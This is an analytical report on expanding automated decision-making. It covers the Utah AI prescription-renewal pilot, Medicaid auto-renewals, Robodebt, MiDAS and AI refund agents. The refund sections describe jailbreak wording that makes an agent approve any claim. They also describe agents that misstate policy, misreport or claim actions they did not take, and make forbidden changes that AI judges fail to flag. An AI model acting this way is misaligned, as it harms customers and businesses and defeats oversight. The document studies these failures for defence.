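Some patients appear in the record several times. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many people returning almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If 250 renewals came from 100 people, and each person's renewals tended to be all safe or all unsafe, the record would provide little more evidence than 100 separate cases. The upper bound on the rate of serious harm would rise from 1.2% to about 3%.

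Finally, harm may appear after the review has ended. If 250 patients each receive a 90-day supply and the company closes the phase after a month, none will have finished the tablets. Together they provide about 21 patient-years of follow-up. A harm that affects one patient in 100 each year would have about an 81% chance of not appearing in that time. A regulator could reduce this problem by counting a renewal as harmless only after the supply has run out and someone has checked on the patient.

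### The 500 urgent-care visits

Doctronic supported its application with the study by Hayat and colleagues, whose eight authors all own shares in the company. The study covered 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first chatted with the software, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. The patient then had a video visit with a clinician who had already received the note. Afterwards, a language model from OpenAI compared the software's notes with the clinicians' notes.

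The top diagnoses matched in 81% of cases, with a 95% interval of 77.1 to 84.5%. The language model judged all but four pairs of treatment plans compatible, a 99.2% match. The study found no invented diagnoses or unsupported treatments, and gives an upper bound of 0.7% for their true rate.

Some of the agreement may have come from the software's influence on the clinicians, who read its note first. The study acknowledges this and recommends a test with clinicians who have not seen the note. The influence could be large. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), primary care doctors saw patients who had already talked to an AI system called AMIE. In 25 of 44 responses, the doctors said the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. That may have improved the care, but the doctor's decision is then no longer an independent check on the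 AI.

The 99.2% figure also depends on a generous definition of agreement. In one of the study's printed examples, the software's first diagnosis for a 41-year-old woman with a sore throat was a viral infection, and it suggested an antibiotic only if a test confirmed strep, a bacterial infection. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and decided to treat the woman for strep too. The language model counted the two treatment plans as matching. The daughter's illness does not appear in the software's note, so the example also shows how a clinician can find a fact that changes the decision.

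A physician reviewed 97 cases in which the language model had found that the software and the clinician gave different top diagnoses. The physician preferred the software's note in 35 and the clinician's in 9, judged the diagnoses to be the same after all in 36, and could not decide in 17. This is some evidence that the software was often at least as good as the clinicians. However, the physician could tell which notes came from the software by their style, and nobody followed up with the patients to check which diagnosis was right. The study says its findings "show agreement, not accuracy", but still concludes that the software can assess patients safely on its own.

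The patients also differed from those who renew prescriptions. The most common conditions were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis, and the median patient was 39. About half had at least two chronic conditions, but the study did not test whether they should continue their long-term medicines. Covering the renewal pilot's launch, Deseret News reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, which a reader could easily have taken as a result about renewals.

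### From renewing a drug to starting one

According to an extract on gutsandgrowth, Sara Gerke and her colleagues warned that the renewal pilot could pave the way for AI to write first prescriptions by itself. If software reliably confirms identities, records allergies, checks for drug interactions and stops when a rule requires it during renewals, it will probably do these things when starting a patient on a drug too. But a good renewal record isn't evidence that the software can make a diagnosis or choose between treatments.

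Patients who seek renewals have also usually shown that they can tolerate the drug. Suppose 1,000 people start a blood-pressure drug and 80 stop within three months because of side effects. Only the other 920 ask for renewals. Software could handle all 920 correctly without showing that it could have identified the 80 in advance. First prescriptions therefore carry a risk that rarely arises in renewals, however many the software handles.

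A good record on one kind of renewal may also not apply to another. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic hoped to add injectable drugs, including the GLP-1 drugs used for diabetes and weight loss, once the system had proved safe and effective. Doctors usually start these drugs at a low dose and raise it over several months. A patient requesting a refill may therefore need a different dose, which Doctronic's software is not allowed to prescribe. Thousands of correct renewals of a fixed daily tablet would provide little evidence of whether the software recognises when a dose should change.

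A regulator can use the old record to reduce new testing if the new task uses the same information, involves similar patients and can go wrong in the same ways. Where the tasks differ, the company needs new cases that test the difference. For a first prescription, these should include patients who should not be prescribed anything, since software used mostly for patients already taking a drug may rarely have handled such cases.

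### Starting small

Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models a similar problem in economics, a long partnership in which neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. The partners jointly set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the best equilibria, they generally start with low stakes and raise them, and their behavior quickly reveals who is trustworthy.

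A good record is weak evidence of honesty when the stakes are about to jump, because even a cheat has reason to behave well until they do. In a simplified example, a shopkeeper places orders with a new supplier, who may be a cheat planning to take a payment and disappear. The cheat values a dollar next month at 90 cents today. If this month's order is worth $100 and next month's will be worth $105, waiting is worth only $94.50, so the cheat takes the $100 now. If next month's order will be worth $200, waiting is worth $180, so the cheat behaves perfectly for another month.

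Watson also finds that trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at first. In the example, even if only one supplier in 100 is honest, the shopkeeper can risk $1 on a first order for the chance of finding a partner worth thousands.

The model fits Doctronic the company better than its software. A company can choose to take extra care while the state is watching and cut costs later, when it handles more patients and doctors check fewer of them. Ordinary software errors don't depend on incentives, so raising the stakes slowly doesn't expose them sooner. A fault that affects only patients with a rare combination of drugs will stay hidden until the software handles such a patient, whatever the stakes.

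The separation in the model also depends on partners noticing betrayal. A shopkeeper knows when goods fail to arrive, but a clinic may never hear about a patient's bleed. If harm takes six months to come to light and review shrinks after three, the stakes rise before anyone learns of the harm. The shopkeeper also decides how much of their own money to risk, while Utah and Doctronic set the stakes for patients, who can only accept or decline the service.

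Commitment also matters. Watson contrasts the quick separation with the result of his 1999 work, which applied a strong test of whether partners would renegotiate. Utah's contract with Doctronic is easy to change or end, so the written phases are not a firm commitment, and the company can press for lighter review before it reaches the agreed number of cases.

The idea of a trustworthy or untrustworthy type fits software only while the software stays the same. An updated version is in some ways a new program with the old one's reputation, even if the update improves it on average. A good record for one copy of a program applies to every copy with the same settings, information and kind of patients, whereas one doctor's good record is little evidence about another doctor. The copies also share every fault, so an error that looks rare in one clinic can harm patients in 100 clinics before anyone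 connects the cases.

A company can test an update by giving the new version hundreds of old cases and comparing its decisions with the previous version's, which would be impossible with a doctor. This would quickly show whether the new version approves renewals that the old one refused. It would not fully test the interview, because the new version might ask questions that the old patients were never asked. To test that, doctors would again have to review new patients' cases.

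## Automated rechecks of public benefits

Governments let software renew benefits well before Utah let it renew prescriptions, and on a much larger scale. In May 2026, US states automatically renewed coverage for about 2.7 million people in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and CHIP, a related program for children. That was 48% of everyone due for a recheck that month, according to the *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility Operations and Enrollment Snapshot* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that oversees both programs. By comparison, Doctronic's software in Utah completed fewer than 600 requests in nine months.

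Benefits agencies have also produced two of the best-documented failures of automated decision-making. In Australia and Michigan, they used software to demand money from people who often owed nothing.

### From data match to decision

A recheck usually starts with a data match, in which the agency compares what it knows about a person, such as their household and last declared income, with other records, such as the wages their employer reported. It then applies an eligibility rule, for example a household income limit for adults. If the records show that the person still qualifies, the agency renews the benefit. Otherwise it asks for documents, and then renews or ends the benefit. If the agency thinks it overpaid in the past, it may also demand the money back.

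Software can handle any of these steps, including ending a benefit because nobody answered a letter.

Three kinds of software could do this work. Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote, such as "renew if income is below the limit". Machine-learning software finds patterns in past cases and might use them to score how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. A language model can read free text, such as a letter explaining why someone's hours changed. Medicaid's automatic renewals, Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and the welfare system in Trelleborg, Sweden, used fixed rules to make decisions. A federal appeals ruling published by FindLaw describes MiDAS's logic trees, chains of yes-or-no rules that the agency had programmed, although Bloomberg Law called the system "faulty AI" in a headline.

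These cases therefore provide little evidence about how well a language model would judge a claim, but better evidence about what agencies do once software lets them decide far more claims than their staff could.

### Medicaid's automatic renewals

Federal rules require a state to try to renew Medicaid coverage using reliable information it already has before it asks the person for anything. This is called an ex parte renewal. If it succeeds, the person receives a notice and usually has nothing to do. Otherwise, the state sends a form, which most people have at least 30 days to return. A state can renew coverage based on a data match alone, but before ending coverage because of one, it must give the person a chance to supply more information.

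However, a state can end coverage if the person does not reply. In May 2026, 15% of the people due for renewal lost coverage for such procedural reasons, while states found only 5% ineligible. Figures from the Kentucky Health Benefit Exchange show a similar pattern in one group of 51,576 people. The state renewed 43,172 of them automatically and another 4,184 from a form. It found 1,032 ineligible and dropped 3,004 for procedural reasons, more than a third of those it had not renewed automatically.

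Some people who ignore the form have found a job with insurance or moved away, so a procedural termination isn't always a mistake. But changes in two states in 2025 suggest that many people who lose coverage this way still qualify. During the pandemic recovery, temporary federal waivers let states renew more people automatically, for example by relying on the income check for SNAP, the federal food assistance program. The waivers expired on 30 June 2025. States could adopt several of these methods permanently, but California and New Hampshire dropped most of them. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026) compared the quarters before and after the waivers expired.

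| | Automatic renewals, before | Automatic renewals, after | All renewals, before | All renewals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 78.0% | 35.7% | 90.8% | 69.2% |
| New Hampshire | 74.4% | 26.8% | 86.6% | 64.2% |

In both states, renewals by form replaced only about half of the lost automatic renewals. A fifth of recipients are unlikely to have stopped qualifying in the same quarter, although some of the missing renewals may only have been late. No other state's automatic rate fell by more than ten percentage points. The two states had narrowed what the software was allowed to rely on, though it had not become less accurate. As a result, people who would have kept their coverage without noticing had to find, complete and return a form.

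Automatic renewal rates still ranged from 7% in one state to 82% in another in May 2026. A person's chance of losing coverage over paperwork therefore depends partly on how much their state lets its software approve.

### The 2023 household error

Pandemic rules had stopped states from removing most people from Medicaid. When those rules ended in spring 2023, states had to recheck everyone. Many of their systems tested whether a whole household could be renewed, although the law required a separate test for each person, and the rechecks made this mistake much more damaging.

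Children can qualify for coverage at much higher incomes than their parents. CMS's *Ensuring Compliance with Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements* (2023) puts the adult limit at or below 133% of the federal poverty level in most states and the median limit for children at 255%. Suppose a mother and son have an income at 180% of the poverty level. The state's data show that the son still qualifies and the mother probably doesn't. The state should renew the son at once and send the mother a form. Under the faulty rule, it renewed neither of them and sent a form covering both. If the mother threw the form away because she knew she earned too much, her son lost his insurance too.

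CBS News reported that 29 states and the District of Columbia told the federal government they had the problem. They had to pause the affected terminations and restore coverage to nearly 500,000 people, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023).

The error could be detected from a state's renewal rates, without examining individual cases. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Breaking News CMS Reveals States Are Incorrectly Processing Ex Parte Renewals* (2023) explained that a correct system should renew a larger share of children than of adults, because children's income limits are higher. If a state's two rates were the same, something was probably wrong. Comparing rates can reveal a systematic fault that a reviewer reading one file at a time might miss, since each file shows only a family that failed to return a form.

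The half-million figure understates how many children lost coverage for administrative reasons that year because it leaves out Texas, where automatic renewals were "barely happening at all", according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto Renewal* (2023). By then Texas had ended coverage for 500,000 to 750,000 children. Some had become ineligible, but the comparison suggests that automating very few renewals can be at least as harmful as automating them with a serious bug.

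### More frequent checks from 2027

The budget law Congress passed in July 2025 will add to this work. From January 2027, states that expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults must check that many of those adults either work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month or are exempt. States must also recheck this group's eligibility every six months instead of every year.

More frequent rechecks cause more people to lose coverage for procedural reasons. Suppose 15% of people lose coverage this way at each recheck, and none of them return. At the end of a year, 85 of every 100 people are still covered if there was one annual recheck, and about 72 if there were two half-yearly ones. The real difference could be smaller, because people who have just completed one form may cope better with the next.

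States already have trouble processing renewals and applications on time. In the median state, the share of renewals still unfinished at the end of the month rose from 4.3% in the second quarter of 2025 to 7.0% in the first quarter of 2026. In North Dakota it reached 24.8%. The median share was still far lower than in 2023, when it reached 18%. The median state also took more than 30 days to process 21.9% of new applications, and callers in Hawaii waited an average of 193 minutes.

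States can prepare by connecting more records. *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026), a survey of state officials, found that half of states run Medicaid and SNAP eligibility through connected systems and that 15 use SNAP's verified income data to enrol or renew people. The same data can show that someone meets the work requirement or is exempt from it. A state without such links will have to ask more people for proof.

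The new checks are harder to automate than an income test, because no single record shows how many hours someone worked, volunteered or studied last month. A language model could help by reading payslips and letters from employers, but Georgetown's indicators, such as backlogs and waiting times, do not show whether any state uses one this way. If a state does, the model in effect decides any case where its reading goes directly into a rule that ends coverage.

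### How Robodebt widened an existing check

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services had compared the earnings that benefit recipients reported with those that employers reported to the tax office. According to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), these comparisons produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. An officer would read the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, demand detailed pay records from the employer.

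Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the department asked recipients to explain a discrepancy online. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the software spread their earnings evenly across the period their employer had reported and treated the result as their actual fortnightly earnings.

Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other 13, and reported all this correctly. Averaged over the year, her $13,000 becomes $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $500 in every fortnight she claimed and to owe back much of her benefit. The law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so the calculation was unlawful as well as wrong.

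The change moved several limits at once.

| | Earlier checks | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| What a mismatch could lead to | A review by an officer | A debt, unless the recipient explained it |
| Who collected the evidence | The department, from employers if necessary | The recipient |
| Cases a year | About 20,000 | About 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |
| Human involvement | An officer on each case | As little as possible |
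| Period covered | One year at a time | Several past years, back to 2010–11 |

Data matching was old, and staff had sometimes averaged income before, as ministers and officials could point out. But staff had averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the average was accurate. The department continued to use averaging without the conditions that had made it fairly safe.

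It also had good warning that many people would not respond. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, according to the overview by the royal commission into the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Some letters went to old addresses, and the department had left out its compliance team's phone number so that people would respond online. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had been through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging.

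The department introduced the scheme in stages. From July 2015, staff applied the new method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. A limited release of about 1,000 online cases followed in July 2016, and in September the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases its officers had previously investigated in a year. However, it had not properly evaluated the pilot or the manual stage, so their results could not have stopped the expansion.

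### Who approved each step

The royal commission's account shows how a proposal can pass through several levels of approval while its most important feature becomes hidden. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. On 12 February 2015, the Department of Human Services sent ministers a proposal that mentioned the need for new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that the departments should develop the idea and work on the necessary legal changes.

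By 3 March, the version for Cabinet stated that the scheme needed no legislation. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March, and the government included it in the May budget, expecting the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The minister had approved a plan to change the law, and Cabinet had approved one that apparently required no change. Neither had openly approved averaging people's income without changing the law. Robodebt therefore counts as scope creep despite Cabinet's approval, because Cabinet did not have an honest description of what it was widening.

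The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the Cabinet submission. It also found that Serena Wilson of the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It concluded that four others, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

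Wilson's deception helps explain the Ombudsman's findings. Glenn's report criticised the letters, the website and the poor planning, but accepted that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. This was true only in the narrow sense that the software did the sums correctly, because the department lacked the information it needed to know whether a debt existed. For the next two years, ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

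In individual appeals, some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department followed those rulings in the cases concerned but kept using the method for everyone else. In August 2018, an outside law firm's draft advice also said that averaging was not permissible, but the Department of Social Services never had the advice finalised or acted on it. The government stopped using the method in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt.

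The government then refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026, a court approved a further $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, and the total cost to the government has passed $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Some victims went without food, and some died by suicide.

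The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. An expert would hardly have needed the code to see the problem with Robodebt, because a one-sentence description of the averaging rule was enough to reveal it. The Cabinet submission did not include such a description, possibly because it would have exposed the problem.

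### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan made almost the same mistake earlier. Its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Carr (2024) writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state was short of money after the recession, and that auditors had found the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

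The court opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, published on Justia, describes how MiDAS flagged a claim, sent a questionnaire, used a logic tree to reach a finding, issued a notice of fraud and began to collect the money. A person could carry out some of these stages, but the software could also complete all of them by itself.

MiDAS flagged people whose employers had paid them during a quarter in which they also claimed benefits. If an employer had not listed earnings week by week, an "income-spreading" formula divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Someone who worked for five weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits for eight would therefore seem to have worked all 13 weeks.

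The accusation was more serious than in Australia, because fraud requires an intention to deceive. MiDAS inferred that intention, and made a finding of fraud, when people ticked certain answers or did not answer the questionnaire within ten days. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in another opinion that some questionnaires went to online accounts people had stopped using, and that the software examined claims up to six years old.

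The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency's first review, of 22,427 cases, found a 93% error rate. According to *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, an article from the Michigan small-business association SBAM, the complete review reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer had made alone. It also reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings in cases the computer had started and then referred to an investigator.

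Human involvement seems to have helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. But a 44% reversal rate is terrible for decisions that an investigator had handled. One likely reason is that the investigators started from the same bad figures. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), published partway through the agency's review of the cases with some staff involvement, reported that 72% of the reversals so far involved averaged quarterly wages. The doctors who check Doctronic's renewals have a similar problem because they rely on what the software has gathered.

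The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement, approved by a court in January 2024, covered only about 3,000 people. A deadline excluded many others, because the state's supreme court had limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). By the time of the settlement, some victims had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

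The US work requirement could lead to the same error. It applies month by month, but employers generally report wages to states by quarter. A state that spreads a quarter's wages evenly over three months could conclude that someone fell short of the requirement in a month when they worked full time.

### Trelleborg and its imitators

In 2017, Trelleborg, a municipality in southern Sweden, began automating decisions on social assistance, a last-resort payment for people who cannot support themselves. Recipients generally must reapply every month. The municipality used robotic process automation, which copies information between computer systems and applies fixed rules. Monthly reapplications suit this method because a caseworker has usually already looked into the person's situation.

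The approach spread as a publicly funded project helped other municipalities try what became known as the Trelleborg model. In Kungsbacka, many of the caseworkers resigned over plans to introduce it. They objected that deciding on social assistance also means noticing when a family needs other help, which resembles the Utah doctors' argument about refills. It was also unclear whether municipalities could legally automate decisions until Sweden changed its local government law in 2022 to allow it.

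Each new municipality had to choose the system for itself, and its staff could object before the system reached the public. In Australia, one national department could increase the number of cases almost fortyfold without persuading anyone outside the government.

### Automating approvals but not refusals

Some people conclude from these cases that software should be allowed to approve benefits but should refer every possible refusal to a person. A wrongful approval usually costs the government money, while a wrongful refusal can leave someone unable to pay for rent or medicine. Medicaid's rules partly follow this policy, and its automatic renewals have kept millions of people covered. Robodebt and MiDAS automated decisions against people and ended in refunds and lawsuits.

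The comparison is confounded because both failures also relied on averaged income, which gives wrong answers whether a person or a computer applies it. Australian staff used Robodebt's method by hand for a year before the online system was ready. Requiring a person to make every adverse decision would not have corrected the method, but it would have limited the damage. The government wanted to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken its officers 43 years at 20,000 cases a year.

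Approvals are also difficult to separate from refusals in practice. The household error occurred in software meant to approve people. When it failed to approve an eligible child, the child entered a process that ended coverage by default if nobody replied. A rule against automated refusals would therefore also have to require a person to review the case before the agency stops a benefit over a missing reply. In May 2026, this would have meant reviewing about 850,000 Medicaid cases. States with backlogs could not review every case, but they could start with people whose records suggest they still qualify, such as children.

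The policy's other weakness is that wrongful approvals can hurt recipients, because an agency may later ask for the money back. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (July 2021) reported on pandemic claims that the state had already paid. A later state audit estimated that $10.2 billion had gone to ineligible or potentially ineligible people, according to Bridge Michigan. The agency had waived more than 62,000 overpayments by October 2022. The problem did not depend on whether software or staff had approved the claims. Robodebt was also an attempt to recover benefits that the government had approved years earlier.

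Debts from wrongful approvals grow with time. If software overpays someone by $80 a fortnight, they owe $80 if the agency notices after one payment, but $4,160 if it notices after two years, and by then they have probably spent the money. Errors can easily last that long because people rarely complain about an approval and may not know it was wrong. Checking a sample of approvals soon after they take effect would keep most of these debts small.

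The risk of having to repay benefits renewed by mistake is greatest for cash benefits. Medicaid pays for treatment, so a person whose coverage continues by mistake is less likely to be billed later. The good results of automatic approvals in Medicaid do not justify letting software renew prescriptions for blood thinners, because a wrongly approved prescription can injure the patient directly.

Agencies can also protect people by limiting which debts they collect. The royal commission recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovering social security debts. Robodebt at first went back only about five years, so that limit would have prevented little of it. A much shorter limit for people who reported their income honestly would do more, and it would leave the cost of a wrongful approval with the agency that chose to automate it.

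## Refunds and small payments by customer service agents

A shop that refunds too much usually absorbs the loss, whereas a benefits agency that overpays someone may later demand the money back. The shop needs no waiver to change how much its AI customer service agent may refund, so it can do so whenever it likes.

### From complaint to payment

Suppose a woman tells a shop's chat agent that her $38 kettle arrived cracked. The agent asks for her email address and order number and checks that they match. It looks up the refund policy, which might cover damaged goods for 30 days after delivery. It then compares $38 with its ceiling, the most it may refund in one case without involving an employee. If the ceiling is $50, the agent asks her to confirm the refund and instructs the payment system to return the money to her card. A log records what she asked for, what the agent found and what it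 paid. If the kettle had cost $70, the agent would have passed the case to an employee.

A refund limit is most dependable when the payment system enforces it. If a company just writes "do not refund more than $50" in the agent's instructions, the limit holds only if the language model keeps following them while a customer argues. A payment system that rejects every refund above $50 does so whatever the customer says. It can't tell whether a product is really broken, though, so the limit caps the size of each mistake but doesn't make mistakes less frequent.

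A ceiling per case also lets a customer exceed it by making several requests. Someone who ordered twelve $50 items could ask for twelve separate refunds and receive $600. To prevent this, the shop needs another limit, such as a monthly total for each customer.

### Raising the ceiling from $50 to $200

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month. Of these, 6,000 are for $50 or less and average $30, 3,000 are between $50 and $200 and average $110, and the rest are larger. The agent wrongly pays 2% of the requests it handles.

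With a $50 ceiling, the agent makes 120 wrong payments a month, which cost $3,600. Raising the ceiling to $200 increases the agent's workload by half and adds 60 wrong payments, which cost another $6,600. The expected monthly loss nearly triples, to $10,200.

| Each month | $50 ceiling | $200 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the agent decides | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Total value of those requests | $180,000 | $510,000 |
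| Expected wrong payments, at a 2% error rate | $3,600 | $10,200 |
| The same, if the error rate is 4% on requests above $50 | $3,600 | $16,800 |
| Loss from 500 fraudulent claims made at the ceiling | $25,000 | $100,000 |

The last row describes a deliberate attack. If someone finds wording that makes the agent approve any claim and shares it online, false claims will cluster just below the ceiling. The shop could not have predicted this loss from its past error rate, because honest customers don't choose the amount they claim to get the largest refund.

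Raising the ceiling may still save the shop money. If an employee's time costs $6 per request, automating another 3,000 requests saves $18,000 a month, which is more than the extra wrong payments cost even at a 4% error rate. The shop breaks even when the amount multiplied by the error rate equals the cost of the employee's time, so the break-even amount is $300 at a 2% error rate and $150 at 4%. Employees also approve some bad claims, which raises the break-even amount.

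This calculation leaves out customers whose valid claims the agent refuses. The ceiling doesn't limit those mistakes, which save the shop money, at least until the customers go elsewhere.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A ceiling in the payment system also does not limit what an agent promises. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars over information given by its website chatbot, which did not issue refunds.

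After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it linked to a page where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week of the first purchase. The airline refused to pay, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

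Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

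People also make mistakes when calculating refunds. The award was $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, but the fares and taxes Rivers listed give damages of $670.88. He seems to have made two $10 errors in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour.

The *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decision is good authority that a company can't disown its chatbot's statements, but it has limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. In a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' responsibility for pre-programmed tools.

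Moffatt v. Air Canada leaves open whether an AI agent has authority to commit a company to a payment. Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which covers a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money by. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay full fare. But an agent with a $50 refund limit might wrongly promise a full refund to a man who has already bought a $180 coat. He didn't buy the coat because of the promise, so he may have lost nothing by believing it. To get his $180, he would probably have to show that the promise itself bound the shop. American law on electronic agents lets software form contracts, but it doesn't settle whether this agent could make this promise.

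Two possible defences also remain untested. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that it took reasonable care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A company could instead rely on its terms and conditions. Air Canada tried this but never supplied the relevant terms, so Rivers did not have to decide whether they would have protected it.

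### How reliably agents handle refunds

Researchers usually measure these agents with τ-bench (tau-bench), a test that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) created at Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. One language model plays a customer while the agent under test follows a written policy and uses software tools to look up and change orders. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. The test also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task correctly on all of *k* attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks overall. In the retail section, its chance of completing a task correctly on all of eight attempts was less than 25%.

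Single-attempt scores have risen a lot since then. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), a leaderboard of published results, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first in August 2026 with 91.9%.

Agents look less reliable when they attempt the same task repeatedly. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 four times on each retail task. It succeeded in 79% of attempts. It succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of tasks and at least once on 92%, so on about a third of tasks the same request sometimes worked and sometimes failed. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found a similar drop for a smaller model, from 81.6% success on one attempt to 56.1% on all four.

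If every task had been equally hard, GPT-5 would have succeeded four times in a row on only about 39% of them (0.79^4). Its actual rate was higher, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. A company can look for the kinds of request that usually fail and send them to employees. Requests that fail only sometimes are more troublesome, because an agent may handle one correctly in testing and wrongly for a real customer.

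An agent can also leave the database correct but handle the case badly. Cao and colleagues rescored the results so that an attempt succeeded only if the agent also obeyed the policy, described it accurately, reported data truthfully, did what it claimed to have done, and respected the customer's wishes and questions. GPT-5's score on all four attempts fell from 58% to 24%. It misdescribed the policy in about 17% of retail conversations, the kind of mistake Air Canada had to pay for. The standard is strict, because a trivial misstatement counts as much as a forbidden refund. GPT-5 also judged the attempts, although people who checked a sample of its judgements confirmed 89% of them.

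Newer models break fewer rules but are still inconsistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, running each five times on 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and leaving out the 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors. Consistency was low across all the models, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A company can reduce that error by having ordinary code calculate the refund, so that the model decides only whether the customer qualifies.

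Agents do much worse when the rules are harder to find. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* tests them on banking support, where a typical task requires information from about 19 of 698 documents. In March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of tasks on one attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later scored 37.4% and 20.6%. A good retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle disputed card payments, even though a customer might see both a refund and a dispute as asking for money back.

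Telephone agents have trouble with the identity check, which is the first step. In Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, text agents that reason before answering completed about 85% of tasks, while voice agents completed 26 to 38% in realistic conditions with background noise and interruptions. An agent that mishears one letter of a name or confirmation code can't find the account. Such an error protects the company's money but leaves an honest customer without a refund.

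### Finding the wrong payments

A live shop has no answer key, so it may ask another AI model to read the transcripts and flag mistakes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this on 2,160 simulated conversations. In 0.8% of retail conversations and 19.3% of airline ones, agents without extra safeguards made database changes that the policy forbade. Human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample, and the main AI judge approved at least 10 of them, even when it had the policy. In a typical failure, the judge approved a conversation that ended politely, although the agent had cancelled a booking it should have left alone.

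A stronger judge approved six of the 11. When given the policy document, it caught all 11, but it also rejected most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly. A shop that used it would have to recheck a large share of its good refunds.

A simple rule did better. It flagged any conversation in which the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, and it caught all 11. But the rule works only if someone already knows the right outcome. A shop could create such cases by sending in test customers with claims it knows are invalid, much as retailers use mystery shoppers to check their staff.

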